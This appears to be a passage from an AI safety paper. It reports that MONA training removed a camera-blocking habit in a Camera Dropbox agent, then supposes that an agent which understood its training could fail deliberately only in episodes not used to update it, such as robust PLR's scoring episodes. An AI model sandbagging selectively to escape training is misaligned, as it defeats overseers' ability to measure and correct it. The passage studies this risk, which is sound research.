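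Training would still discourage deliberate failure. In another Camera Dropbox experiment, the agent already blocked the camera at the start, and training with MONA removed the habit. However, that agent had only a habit in a tiny grid and did not understand its training. A student that understood its training might fail deliberately only in episodes that are not used to update it, such as robust PLR's scoring episodes.
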